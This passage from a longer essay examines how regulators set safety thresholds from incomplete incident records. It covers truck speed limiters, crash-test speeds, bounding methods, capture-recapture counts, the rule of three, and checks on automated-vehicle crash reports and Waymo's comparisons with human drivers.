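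NHTSA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis And Initial Regulatory Flexibility Analysis* (2016) used crashes from 2004 to 2013 on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph. It counted only crashes in which the heavy vehicle's speed probably affected the severity, such as those where a truck ran into something. This left 11,056 vehicles in fatal crashes, 9,918 of them combination trucks (a tractor pulling one or more trailers).

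NHTSA could not tell from fatal crashes alone how much safer a slower truck would be, so it combined them with its sample of police-reported crashes. For each travel speed, it estimated what share of the vehicles that crashed were in fatal crashes. It then calculated by what proportion this share would fall if trucks above the proposed cap slowed down to it, and applied that reduction to the number of fatal crashes at each speed. Suppose that 2% of trucks that crash at 75 mph are in fatal crashes, compared with 1.5% at 65 mph. A 65 mph cap would then prevent a quarter of the fatal crashes that happen at 75 mph.

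The proposal gave these estimates for the three speeds:

| Maximum speed | Lives saved each year |
|---|---|
| 60 mph | 162 to 498 |
| 65 mph | 63 to 214 |
| 68 mph | 27 to 96 |

The top of each range is at least three times the bottom. But at either end of the ranges, a 60 mph cap would save between five and six times as many lives as a 68 mph cap. The choice of speed therefore mattered more than the uncertainty within each estimate, at least if the model was broadly right.

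The model covered only one of three likely effects, that slower trucks do less damage when they hit something. NHTSA thought speed limiters would also prevent some crashes, and might cause others if cars ran into the back of slow trucks. It could not estimate either effect reliably, though it believed the benefit would be larger than the harm. It also assumed that the equipment would cost nothing and that almost all owners would leave the limiters alone.

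Leaving out rear-end crashes matters most at 60 mph, because cars come up behind trucks more often the further the trucks fall below the speed of other traffic. The model was therefore least reliable for the speed that seemed to save the most lives. This does not make 68 mph the right answer, because the model also left out the crashes that slower trucks would avoid, and there would probably be most of those at 60 mph too.

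The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small trucking businesses, mainly objected that limiters would make roads more dangerous by forcing trucks to travel more slowly than the cars around them. The American Trucking Associations had asked for speed limiters ten years earlier, but it complained that the agencies had not recommended any of the three speeds or supplied enough data to choose between them. The agencies withdrew the proposal in July 2025, citing gaps in the data and unresolved concerns about safety.

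The trade group's complaint was only partly fair. More data could have narrowed the ranges and filled in the missing effects, but it would not have shown how many deaths are worth accepting for faster deliveries. By NHTSA's figures, choosing 68 mph over 60 mph meant accepting 135 to 402 more deaths a year. The table is useful because it shows this trade-off, although showing it may also have made the proposal harder to defend than one with a single speed.

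### Whether tests should follow the deaths

Some safety advocates think regulators should run crash tests at the speeds at which people die. In January 2005 Public Citizen supported an NHTSA suggestion to raise the speed of the frontal crash test in the agency's consumer rating programme from 35 to 40 mph. In *Comments on Request for Comments; Frontal New Car Assessment Program* (2005), the group noted that only 15% of vehicles in fatal head-on crashes in 2003 were travelling at 35 mph or less, while half were travelling at 50 mph or more.

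These figures came from the national census of fatal crashes, which cannot be used to calculate the risk of death at each speed because it leaves out crashes that everyone survived. Suppose that 1,000 people crash at 50 mph and 5% of them die, while 100 people crash at 70 mph and 30% die. The census would record 50 deaths at 50 mph and 30 at 70 mph, although the risk is six times as high at 70 mph.

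Public Citizen also quoted a statistic that does have a denominator. In NHTSA's crash sample, 0.4% of front-seat occupants in frontal crashes were in crashes where the vehicle's speed changed by 40 mph or more, but these people accounted for 30% of the deaths. Their risk of death was therefore

(0.30 / 0.004) / (0.70 / 0.996) ≈ 107

times that of people in less severe frontal crashes. This is much better evidence about risk than the census provides, even allowing for the errors in how investigators estimate changes in speed.

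The speed data in the census were poor, as Public Citizen acknowledged in the same document. Police officers who attended the crashes estimated the speeds, and the share of crashes with no recorded speed ranged from less than 10% in some states to more than 90% in others, including Illinois and Wisconsin. The estimates were also of travelling speed, while the test speed is the speed at impact. A driver travelling at 50 mph who brakes hard may hit the other car at 35 mph, so the census probably exaggerates how far real crashes exceed the test speed.

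If test speeds simply followed deaths, the figures for head-on crashes would point to 50 mph or more, so even perfect records would not have led to the 40 mph that NHTSA proposed. Public Citizen accepted this smaller increase and argued that a faster test was feasible, citing experimental cars from the 1970s that had protected occupants in 50 mph frontal crashes. It therefore used deaths to argue that the test should be tougher, and engineering to show what was possible. This combination is sensible, but it leaves the exact speed open. NHTSA kept the rating test at 35 mph.

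### The offset test that NHTSA withdrew

A faster or harder test can also shift danger to other people. Public Citizen worried that manufacturers would respond to a 40 mph test by making cars stiffer, which could harm the occupants of vehicles they hit. It wanted a separate rule to prevent this. The same concern had already complicated NHTSA's plans for an offset test, in which only part of the car's front strikes the barrier. Offset crashes tend to crush the passenger compartment and injure people's legs.

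Europe had adopted a 56 km/h offset test in 1996, and several consumer rating programmes ran a similar one at 64 km/h. NHTSA tried 56, 60 and 64 km/h and found that the speed notably affected how many vehicles passed. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection; Anthropomorphic Test Devices* (2005), it estimated that an offset test could prevent between 1,300 and 8,000 leg injuries a year, out of about 85,000 people with leg and hip injuries of that severity in such crashes.

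To check for harm to people in other vehicles, NHTSA took six models whose offset ratings had improved after a redesign and crashed the old and new versions of each into a 1997 Honda Accord. In five of the six pairs, the new version produced a higher head injury score for the dummy driving the Accord, and in four pairs it produced higher chest acceleration. In August 2005 the agency withdrew its plans, saying it needed more research.

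The Insurance Institute objected that the redesigned vehicles often differed in weight and height as well as stiffness. It also had evidence from fatal head-on crashes between vehicles with good and poor offset ratings, in which the driver of the better-rated vehicle was 74% less likely to be the one who died. This comparison uses only fatal crashes, but it avoids the problem of the missing denominator because both drivers were in the same crash. It can show which vehicle protected its driver better, but not how the risk changes with speed.

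A vehicle that protects its own driver may still be dangerous to others. The Institute therefore compared death rates in vehicles hit by rated models, and found lower rates when the model was rated good than when it was rated poor. NHTSA replied that the Institute had not adjusted for the weight, age and model of the vehicles involved. The criticism was reasonable, but NHTSA's own six pairs had a similar weakness. The agency conceded this but argued that the new versions were more dangerous to the Accord whatever the reason.

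Six pairs is also a very small sample. If redesigns had no effect and each pair were equally likely to go either way, at least five of the six would show a higher head injury score about 11% of the time. The results justified more tests, but they were weak evidence that an offset rule would make the whole fleet more dangerous. NHTSA could have limited the test to passenger cars, an option it had raised itself. It estimated that car occupants would receive about 77% of the benefits, and several manufacturers supported some version of the idea.

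### Repeatable numbers and tolerable harm

The main strength of this view is that other people can check the number. If NHTSA reports that a car touched the target at 100 km/h, the manufacturer can run the same test and dispute the result. Disagreements about a complaint file are much harder to settle. A repeatable test also tells companies exactly what the law requires, which matters when they need years to redesign a vehicle.

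A precise test can still measure the wrong thing. A head injury score measures what happens to a crash-test dummy, so regulators need crash and medical data to link it to injuries in people. AI developers have a similar problem when they use a model's abilities as a proxy for the harm it could cause.

The larger weakness is that the number can look like a technical finding when it includes a decision about how much harm to accept. Officials who use a feasibility standard accept the deaths that affordable technology cannot yet prevent, and those who use the 85th-percentile rule accept whatever risk most drivers are willing to impose on others. Both approaches may be defensible, but officials can adopt them without stating how many deaths they expect. The choice of 25 mph for the unbelted air bag test raised the same issue.

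A regulator can take the number from a test and still publish the expected deaths and injuries at alternative thresholds, as NHTSA did for truck speeds. Estimating those deaths and injuries requires incident data with a known denominator, so the regulator still depends on representative records, though less than before. The data can be rougher because an error in the estimated benefits changes the threshold only if it is large enough to change which alternative looks best.

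## What can be concluded when the reporting rate is unknown

The four views differ most on records with an unknown reporting rate. Researchers who want to correct a sample need to know how cases entered it, and people who want to delay rules see the missing rate as a reason not to regulate. But an official often needs to know only whether a risk is above or below some limit, and a record can be good enough to establish that even when it is far too poor to measure the risk.

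### Bounds

The economist Charles Manski helped develop partial identification, a method for data with large gaps. A researcher states the range of values the missing quantity could plausibly take and works out every answer consistent with that range. The lowest and highest answers are the bounds.

Suppose owners of a type of heater report 20 burns per million uses, and the regulator will act if the true rate is above 50. If owners report a share *s* of all burns, the true rate is 20/*s*. The regulator is confident only that *s* is between 10% and 100%, so the true rate could be anywhere from 20 to 200 per million. That range includes 50, so the reports alone do not show whether the regulator should act. But the true rate is below 50 exactly when *s* is above 40%. The regulator therefore only needs to find out whether owners report more than 40% of burns, which a modest survey of owners might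 show.

In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020), Manski and Molinari applied the method early in the coronavirus pandemic. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested only about 0.5% of its people. With no assumption about everyone else, almost any infection rate was possible. They assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, since testing mostly went to those with symptoms or known contact with an infected person. They also assumed that between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative were infected. These assumptions put the infection rate between 0.1% and 51.7% in Illinois, and between 0.8% and 64.5% in New York.

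Ranges that wide do little to help an official decide whether to close schools. The upper bound also depends heavily on the assumption about negative results. If 40% of people who test negative may be infected, and untested people may be infected as often as tested ones, the upper bound is at least 40%, even if every test comes back negative. If Manski and Molinari could have assumed that only 10% of negative results were wrong, the upper bound for Illinois would have fallen to about 28%.

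The same method gave a more useful answer about deaths. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died by 6 April. Manski and Molinari's bounds put the death rate among all infected people between 0.1% and 8.6%, below the rate for confirmed cases. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) ruled out a death rate as low as that of flu by assuming only the direction in which testing was selective.

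The bounds are reliable only if the assumed range of reporting rates includes the true one. If owners report 1% of burns, the true burn rate in the heater example is 2,000 per million, ten times the supposed maximum. A regulator who finds the bounds too wide will also be tempted to narrow them with assumptions that are harder to defend.

### When the direction of the error is enough

Sometimes an official can tell whether the true rate is above or below the limit without a range for the reporting rate. If a file can only undercount burns and has 60 per million, the true rate must be above the limit of 50. If it can only overcount them and has 30 per million, the true rate must be below the limit. The result is uncertain only when the error could be large enough to put the true rate on the other side of the limit, as when a file that undercounts burns has 30 per million.

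This reasoning applies to the earlier cases. Unweighted pedestrian crash data overstate the risk of death, so an official does not need to weight them if they already put the risk at a given speed below the tolerable level. Conversely, CPSC could rely on a minimum estimate for its second magnet rule because the injuries it was sure of already outweighed the rule's cost.

In March 2020 the head of the World Health Organization said that about 3.4% of reported COVID-19 cases had died. Manski and Molinari point out that this was an upper bound on the true ratio if officials had recorded deaths accurately, because many infections went unreported. If deaths were also missed, the reported figure would be lower and might not be an upper bound.

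Many incident files omit some cases that belong in them and include others that do not. CPSC's count of deaths on all-terrain vehicles (ATVs) misses some deaths, but it also includes some that involved other vehicles. According to *2013 Annual Report of ATV-Related Deaths and Injuries* (Topping and Garland, 2015), staff count a death as ATV-related when they cannot tell what kind of off-road vehicle was involved. An official cannot treat a total with both errors as a minimum or a maximum without first removing one of them, for example by dropping the doubtful cases to get a minimum.

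### Two overlapping lists

If two organisations compile separate lists of the same kind of incident, the overlap can give an estimate of how many cases both missed. This method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

Suppose hospitals list 60 burns from a heater and fire departments list 50, with 30 burns on both lists. The hospitals recorded 30 of the fire departments' 50 cases, or 60%. If they also recorded 60% of all burns, the total is about 100. The two lists together contain 80 different burns, so about 20 are on neither.

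CPSC has used a version of this calculation for ATV deaths. One list came from death certificates and the other from everything else, including press reports, medical examiners, hospitals and consumers. With *M* deaths on the first list, *N* on the second and *n* on both, the agency estimated the total as

(*M* + 1)(*N* + 1) / (*n* + 1) − 1.

The 1s added to the formula keep it from failing when the lists have no case in common, and otherwise barely change the result. In the heater example, they change the estimate from 100 to 99. For 2009, CPSC knew of 721 deaths and estimated a total of 799, which implies that it knew of about 90% of them.

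Zhang (2025), in *2024 Report of Deaths and Injuries Involving Off-Highway Vehicles*, found that known deaths on ATVs and similar vehicles rose from 744 in 2019 to 988 in 2020, but could not determine whether the cause was more riding during the pandemic or better reporting to CPSC. If better reporting caused the whole increase, at least 988 people also died in 2019, and CPSC knew of at most 75% of those deaths. If it knew of 90%, as it apparently did for ATVs in 2009, about 827 people died in 2019 and at least 988 in 2020, a rise of at least 19%. The 90% rate may not apply, because reporting may have changed in ten years and the newer count covers more types of vehicle. But injuries in CPSC's separate sample of emergency departments also rose 17%, so at least part of the increase in deaths was probably real.

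Capture-recapture assumes that being on one list does not make a case any likelier to be on the other. This is often untrue. A severe burn is more likely than a mild one to bring both an ambulance and a fire engine, so the lists will overlap more than they would by chance and the estimated total will be too low. If being on one list multiplies the odds of being on the other by *k*, the number of missing cases is

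*k* × (cases only on the first list) × (cases only on the second) / (cases on both).

In the heater example, this is *k* × 30 × 20 / 30, or 20*k*. Raising *k* from 1 to 3 increases the number of missing burns from 20 to 60 and the total from 100 to 140.

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated the number of killings by police by comparing two government lists covering 2003 to 2009 and 2011. It found 1,681 killings on both lists and 3,643 on only one, and estimated that the lists had missed another 2,103, for a total of 7,427. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, thought this total was too low. For one of the lists, 26 states had found cases only through the media, and killings that the media cover are probably also more likely to appear in official homicide reports.

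Two lists alone are not enough to estimate how strongly they depend on each other. Lum and Ball therefore used estimates of dependence between lists of killings in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, where three or more lists existed. Their adjusted total was about 10,000. By the formula above, that corresponds to a *k* of about 2.4, so a fairly modest link between the lists more than doubles the number of missing cases. Killings in wars may be a poor guide to how American agencies keep records, so the figure of 10,000 is much less certain than the conclusion that 7,427 was too low.

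The method also overestimates the total if the two organisations work in different regions, or if clerks fail to notice that two entries describe the same person. If the clerks missed five of the 30 matches in the heater example, the estimate would rise from 100 to 120.

Researchers have used overlapping lists to estimate a reporting rate for the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which relies on voluntary reports. In *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001), researchers compared reports to the system of intussusception, a dangerous blockage of the bowel, after rotavirus vaccination with cases from two other studies. They found 35 matches among 84 cases and estimated that 47% of cases had reached the system, so a simple count of reports would have included only about half of the cases.

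This matters most when the reports look reassuring. The system received 160 reports of intussusception after a replacement vaccine between February 2006 and September 2007. Officials compared the reporting rate with the normal rate in infants and found no increase over the three weeks after vaccination. According to MDedge, their analysis also tried to allow for incomplete reporting. But the cases clustered in the first week, so officials kept monitoring. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* reports that researchers then studied children in health plans that recorded every vaccination, which gave them a denominator, and that their early analyses found no increase in risk either.

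### No recorded incidents

A product with no recorded incidents may still be dangerous. If each use carries a probability *p* of harm, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest risk that is reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, and statisticians call it the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients in which nothing has gone wrong.

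If observers detect only a share *s* of harmful events, the limit becomes 3/(*sn*). Suppose testers run a machine 300 times and record no harm. The risk could be as high as 1% per run, or 2% if the testers would have noticed only half of any harmful events. If nobody can put a minimum on *s*, the clean record gives no useful limit. The formula also assumes that the test runs resemble ordinary use, so 300 runs by trained staff are little evidence of the risk when a child uses the machine.

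The rule of three gives the highest plausible risk, which regulators can mistake for the most likely risk. Suppose an old device fails in two of 100 tests and a new one in none of 100. An official who estimates the old device's risk at 2% but uses the rule of three for the new one will put the new one's risk at 3%, so the device that never failed looks worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about such inconsistent comparisons and about combining several of these limits. If a machine has ten parts and runs 300 times without any part failing, the limit for the whole machine is 1%. An analyst who instead adds up the 1% limits for each part will get 10% from the same 300 runs.

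*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* instead proposes combining the clean record with other knowledge, such as how similar machines have performed, and reporting how likely each level of risk is. The paper says it is "better to be candid than conservative", which is good advice where similar machines exist. For a completely new hazard, the result may depend more on the analyst's starting assumptions than on the tests, and the rule of three at least is easy for anyone to check.

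### Weighing the two errors

Even when a record leaves the true risk uncertain, the regulator still has to decide. It can make two mistakes: adopting a needless rule or failing to prevent a serious harm. Let *p* be the probability that the harm is serious, *N* the cost of a needless rule, and *H* the cost of a missed harm, after subtracting what a rule would have cost. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*N*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pH*. Acting is therefore better when

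*p* > *N* / (*N* + *H*).

If missing a serious harm is nine times as bad as imposing a needless rule, the regulator should act whenever the probability of serious harm is above 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should act only when that probability is above 50%.

In the heater example, the harm is serious if the heater causes more than 50 burns per million uses, which it does if owners report less than 40% of burns. If the regulator considers every reporting rate between 10% and 100% equally likely, the chance that the rate is below 40% is 30/90, or one in three. That chance is high enough to justify acting if missing a serious harm is nine times as bad as imposing a needless rule, but not if the two mistakes are equally bad.

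The probability is the weak point of this method. The regulator could just as easily have treated every true burn rate between 20 and 200 per million as equally likely. The chance of a rate above 50 would then be 150/180, or 83%. That is two and a half times the probability under the first assumption, although both assumptions seem like neutral ways of admitting ignorance. The regulator should act under either assumption if the costs are 1 and 9, but if the costs are equal, the two assumptions lead to opposite decisions and the regulator needs better evidence about reporting.

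Drug approval is a familiar example of this problem, because the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a drug that turns out to be harmful or keep a useful one from patients. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the agency worries far too much about approving harmful drugs, partly because it wants to avoid blame. Patients harmed by an approved drug can often identify the cause, while people who died waiting for a drug are hard to identify. In the air bag dispute, too, some victims were easier to identify than others.

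A general preference for caution cannot settle the choice of safety threshold. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation even without evidence that harm is likely, gives no guidance because regulating and not regulating both create risks. This is less of a problem when a rule's costs are small and well understood, because caution then favors adopting the rule.

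### Safety margins

Agencies often add a safety margin for uncertainty, either by multiplying the estimated risk by some factor or by making assumptions at each step that are likely to overstate it. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, described how the US Environmental Protection Agency did this for chemicals that might cause cancer. It often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, and some of its estimates were for a person who spent their whole life at the most polluted spot. It also used results from the most sensitive strain of laboratory animal. The agency said openly that it sought a "plausible upper bound" on the risk.

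Safety margins added at several steps multiply. If an estimate is the product of five independent factors and analysts double each one to be safe, the result is 32 times too high. Nichols and Zeckhauser also cite a study of a dry-cleaning fluid in which analysts considered just two values for each of three factors. The highest risk estimate was 35,000 times the lowest.

Nichols and Zeckhauser objected mainly that these margins differ in size between hazards, which distorts regulators' priorities and can leave people less safe. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but analysts overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who bans B may push manufacturers towards A, the more dangerous chemical.

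Nichols and Zeckhauser also objected that margins hide a value judgement. How much to spend on avoiding an uncertain harm is a political decision, but the officials who made it usually saw only the inflated estimate. They could not tell how much of the estimate came from evidence and how much from added caution, so they might add a margin of their own or start to discount every estimate they received. The Mercatus Center (2012) made a similar complaint about federal agencies a quarter of a century later.

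Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted regulators to use the average of the possible risks, weighted by how likely each one is. If there is a 90% chance that a chemical causes cancer in one person in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it does so in one in 10,000, the average is 1.9 in 100,000. Regulators would usually have used the higher figure, 10 in 100,000, which is about five times the average. The average is a better basis for comparing hazards, but it depends on the 90% and the 10%, which may be little more than guesses for a poorly understood chemical.

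In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration argued that Congress may be wrong to think risk experts are overcautious. A safety margin at one step of an estimate can also make up for what analysts left out at another, such as unreported harms.

A margin for unreported harms is an assumption about the reporting rate. In the heater example, a regulator that doubles the 20 reported burns per million gets 40 and does nothing, while one that multiplies them by five gets 100 and issues a rule. The first has assumed that owners report half of all burns, and the second that they report a fifth. If the second regulator publishes the reported figure, the factor and its reason for choosing that factor, manufacturers and consumer groups can argue about whether a fifth is realistic. If it publishes only the 100, they may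 not know that it made the assumption.

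## Who can check the reports: automated vehicles

An assumption about the reporting rate is easier to accept if someone independent can test it. That is difficult for automated vehicles because the companies that build and operate them write most of the crash reports. These companies also need permission to put more vehicles on the road, and might not get it if their vehicles fell short of a threshold such as "safer than a human driver". People who want rules to wait for open data would not base a threshold on these records. Those who would rather correct a flawed sample think outsiders can check enough of the companies' records against police reports and insurance claims.

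### What companies must report

In 2021 NHTSA issued its Standing General Order, which requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance systems. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's driverless taxis, does all the driving, though often only in certain places or weather. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human driver must watch the road throughout. For both, a crash on a public road counts if the system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

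NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has set the reporting criteria since June 2025. A company must report a crash within five days of learning that it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also applies if any vehicle needed a tow. Milder crashes involving these systems go into monthly reports, but only if they damaged property. The damage must be likely to exceed $1,000, unless the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle in the crash. Companies that fail to report fully and truthfully face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

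Before the amendment, operators of automated driving systems had to report even minor scratches. The $1,000 threshold mainly removes reports of another driver bumping a stationary automated car, which NHTSA thought unlikely to reveal defects. A fall in reports after June 2025 is therefore not evidence that automated vehicles became safer.

The amendment may also have affected injury counts. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a web page comparing the company's crashes with those of human drivers, says operators must report every crash with an alleged injury. But the amended order seems to exempt a crash in which another car bumps a stationary automated vehicle, causes less than $1,000 of damage and leaves someone with a sore neck who does not need to go to hospital. Waymo may report such cases anyway. If it does not, its reported injury rate since June 2025 will be slightly too low.

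NHTSA reviewed the order in 2026 and kept it unchanged. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency said the order named 106 companies and that it expected about 9,100 new crash reports a year, more than half of them about automated driving systems. NHTSA also plans to make the order a permanent regulation. Otherwise, the reporting duty lasts only three years from April 2025.

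### What the public file leaves out

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies can ask it to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the written narrative of the crash. The agency also removes personal information and the exact date.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that its crash data are not statistically representative. Some manufacturers receive data from their cars almost immediately after a crash, while others may hear about it only if the owner complains and mentions that the driving automation was on. Companies must pass on new information but do not have to look for it. They also do not have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so the data lack the denominator needed to calculate crash rates.

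NHTSA's crash file is a poor guide to which company is safest. Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, citing Reuters, reported in late 2024 that Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes in the file. But Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, pointed out that Tesla had more cars with driver assistance on the road than other companies and collected more crash data in real time. A company that monitors its cars closely can therefore look less safe than one that does not.

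Several people and organisations asked NHTSA in 2026 to require mileage figures or independent verification, but the agency refused both requests. It described the order as an early warning of defects and said it was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. It also argued that verification would delay reports, and that it already checks them against police reports, news stories and complaints. The refusals are reasonable if the aim is to find defects, because a single crash can reveal one. But they also mean that nobody can use the order alone to tell whether a fleet meets a threshold expressed as a crash rate.

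Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, sorted 3,773 filings into 2,668 separate incidents and identified other ways the reports can mislead. Waymo records "none" as the driver of a driverless car, whereas Cruise, General Motors' now-closed robotaxi company, recorded a remote operator. A search of the 2021–2024 reports for crashes with no driver therefore returns 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. Towing is also a bad measure of severity. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was, probably because operators collect cars that cannot resume driving even when the damage is slight.

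The narratives are less complete than the coded fields, so anyone who relies on them will miss some serious crashes. Jang used a language model to classify, from the narrative alone, whether a crash was serious enough to report to the police. Of 112 crashes in which an air bag had gone off, the model classed 20 as not serious enough, and none of those 20 narratives mentioned the air bag. The operators had recorded the deployment elsewhere on the form.

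### How to compare a fleet with human drivers

Claims that an automated vehicle is safer than a human driver usually compare crashes per mile. If *c* is the fleet's number of crashes, *m* its mileage, *h* the rate of police-reported human crashes and *u* the share of human crashes that police never hear about, then

reduction = 1 − (*c* / *m*) / (*h* / (1 − *u*)).

The human crash rate used for comparison has to come from similar roads. Waymo uses police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Its benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. The injury crash rate of Waymo's San Francisco fleet is 90% lower than the local benchmark, but would be only 66% lower than the Phoenix benchmark.

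The two crash rates being compared must also count the same thing. The United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. An automated fleet's rate counts each of its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with 1.9 would make a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers look about 1.8 times as dangerous.

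Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table gives its results for that mileage. The intervals are based on the Waymo crash counts implied by the rates (about 183, 80 and 3) and don't include any uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
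| Air bag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo says it uses the same methods here as in its peer-reviewed papers. The latest, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo's summary of that study reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025) reports 85% fewer serious injury crashes.

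Waymo increases the human benchmark for injuries on the assumption that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, a figure it takes from Blincoe and colleagues. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be 2.56 per million miles and the reduction 74% instead of 82%. If half of human injury crashes went unreported, the reduction would be 87%. Waymo's rate is below the benchmark in all three cases. The adjustment has a larger effect on crashes that only damage property. Waymo's page cites two figures for the share of these crashes that go unreported, 60% and 69.7%. The first would multiply the police-reported rate by 2.5 and the second by 3.3.

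The choice of which crashes to count can affect the comparison more than the adjustment does. According to Jang's summary of an earlier study by Kusano and colleagues, Waymo's injury crash rate over its first 7.1 million driverless miles was 80% below the human benchmark, while its police-reported crash rate was 55% below. Counting every minor contact produces much higher rates. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares human ride-hail drivers, automated vehicles with a safety driver and driverless fleets in San Francisco. Its figures range from 14.1 to 63.9 crashes per million miles, and the vehicles with a safety driver crashed about as often as the human drivers.

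A less obvious problem with injury counts is that many driverless cars are empty when they crash. Jang found no passengers in 52% of driverless crashes. In the more severe crashes that Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving a driverless vehicle and in 66% of those involving human drivers. The figure was 44% when the driverless vehicle had someone inside. Empty cars therefore seem to account for about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%, though trips with passengers may also differ in route and speed. Having no one inside does prevent injuries, but the resulting drop in the injury rate isn't evidence of better driving.

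### What outsiders have been able to check

Three researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which auto insurers fund, read the narratives of automated vehicle crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 for a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They judged only 22% of 736 crashes to be reportable or possibly reportable.

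Only Waymo published enough mileage for a comparison with human drivers. Collision Repair Mag reports that researchers counted 64 rear-end crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, and 900,509 police-reported ones in about 222 billion human-driven miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall, 91% lower for hitting another vehicle from behind, and 40% lower for being hit from behind.

This result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers judged reportable. They judged fewer than one in five of the crashes in which Waymo recorded no driver to be reportable. Counting all of them would raise Waymo's rate from about 1.3 to more than 6 per million miles. That is well above the human rate of 4.1, but only because it would compare every Waymo crash, however minor, with human crashes serious enough to reach the police.

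Results also varied by city. IIHS's own summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, reports that Waymo crashed 35% less often than local human drivers in San Francisco, 71% less often in Los Angeles and 76% less often in Phoenix. In Austin its rate was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance over which human drivers would have had about two crashes. The 35% reduction in San Francisco is far smaller than the 90% reduction Waymo reports for injury crashes, partly because injury crashes fell by more than other crashes overall. The benchmark probably matters too, because Teoh and colleagues used human crash rates for entire urban areas, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use.

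Insurance claims are another check, because people who make a claim against Waymo have their own reasons to report incidents. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Compared with all human drivers, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

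None of these studies independently measured Waymo's mileage, and most of the crash reports also came from Waymo. But Waymo's reported crash rate is so far below that of human drivers that modest errors would not close the gap. Even without the adjustment for unreported human crashes, the rates would match only if Waymo had hidden about 510 injury crashes, nearly three in four of its total, or had driven 71 million miles instead of 271 million. Neither seems plausible, because injured people often call the police, a lawyer or a journalist, and it would be hard to fake a taxi service of that size. This argument would be much weaker for a fleet that claimed to be 10% safer than human drivers.

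### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than the human one. This is the rule of three again, applied to a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

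3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

The required mileage depends on the human death rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would reduce the requirement to about 224 million miles.

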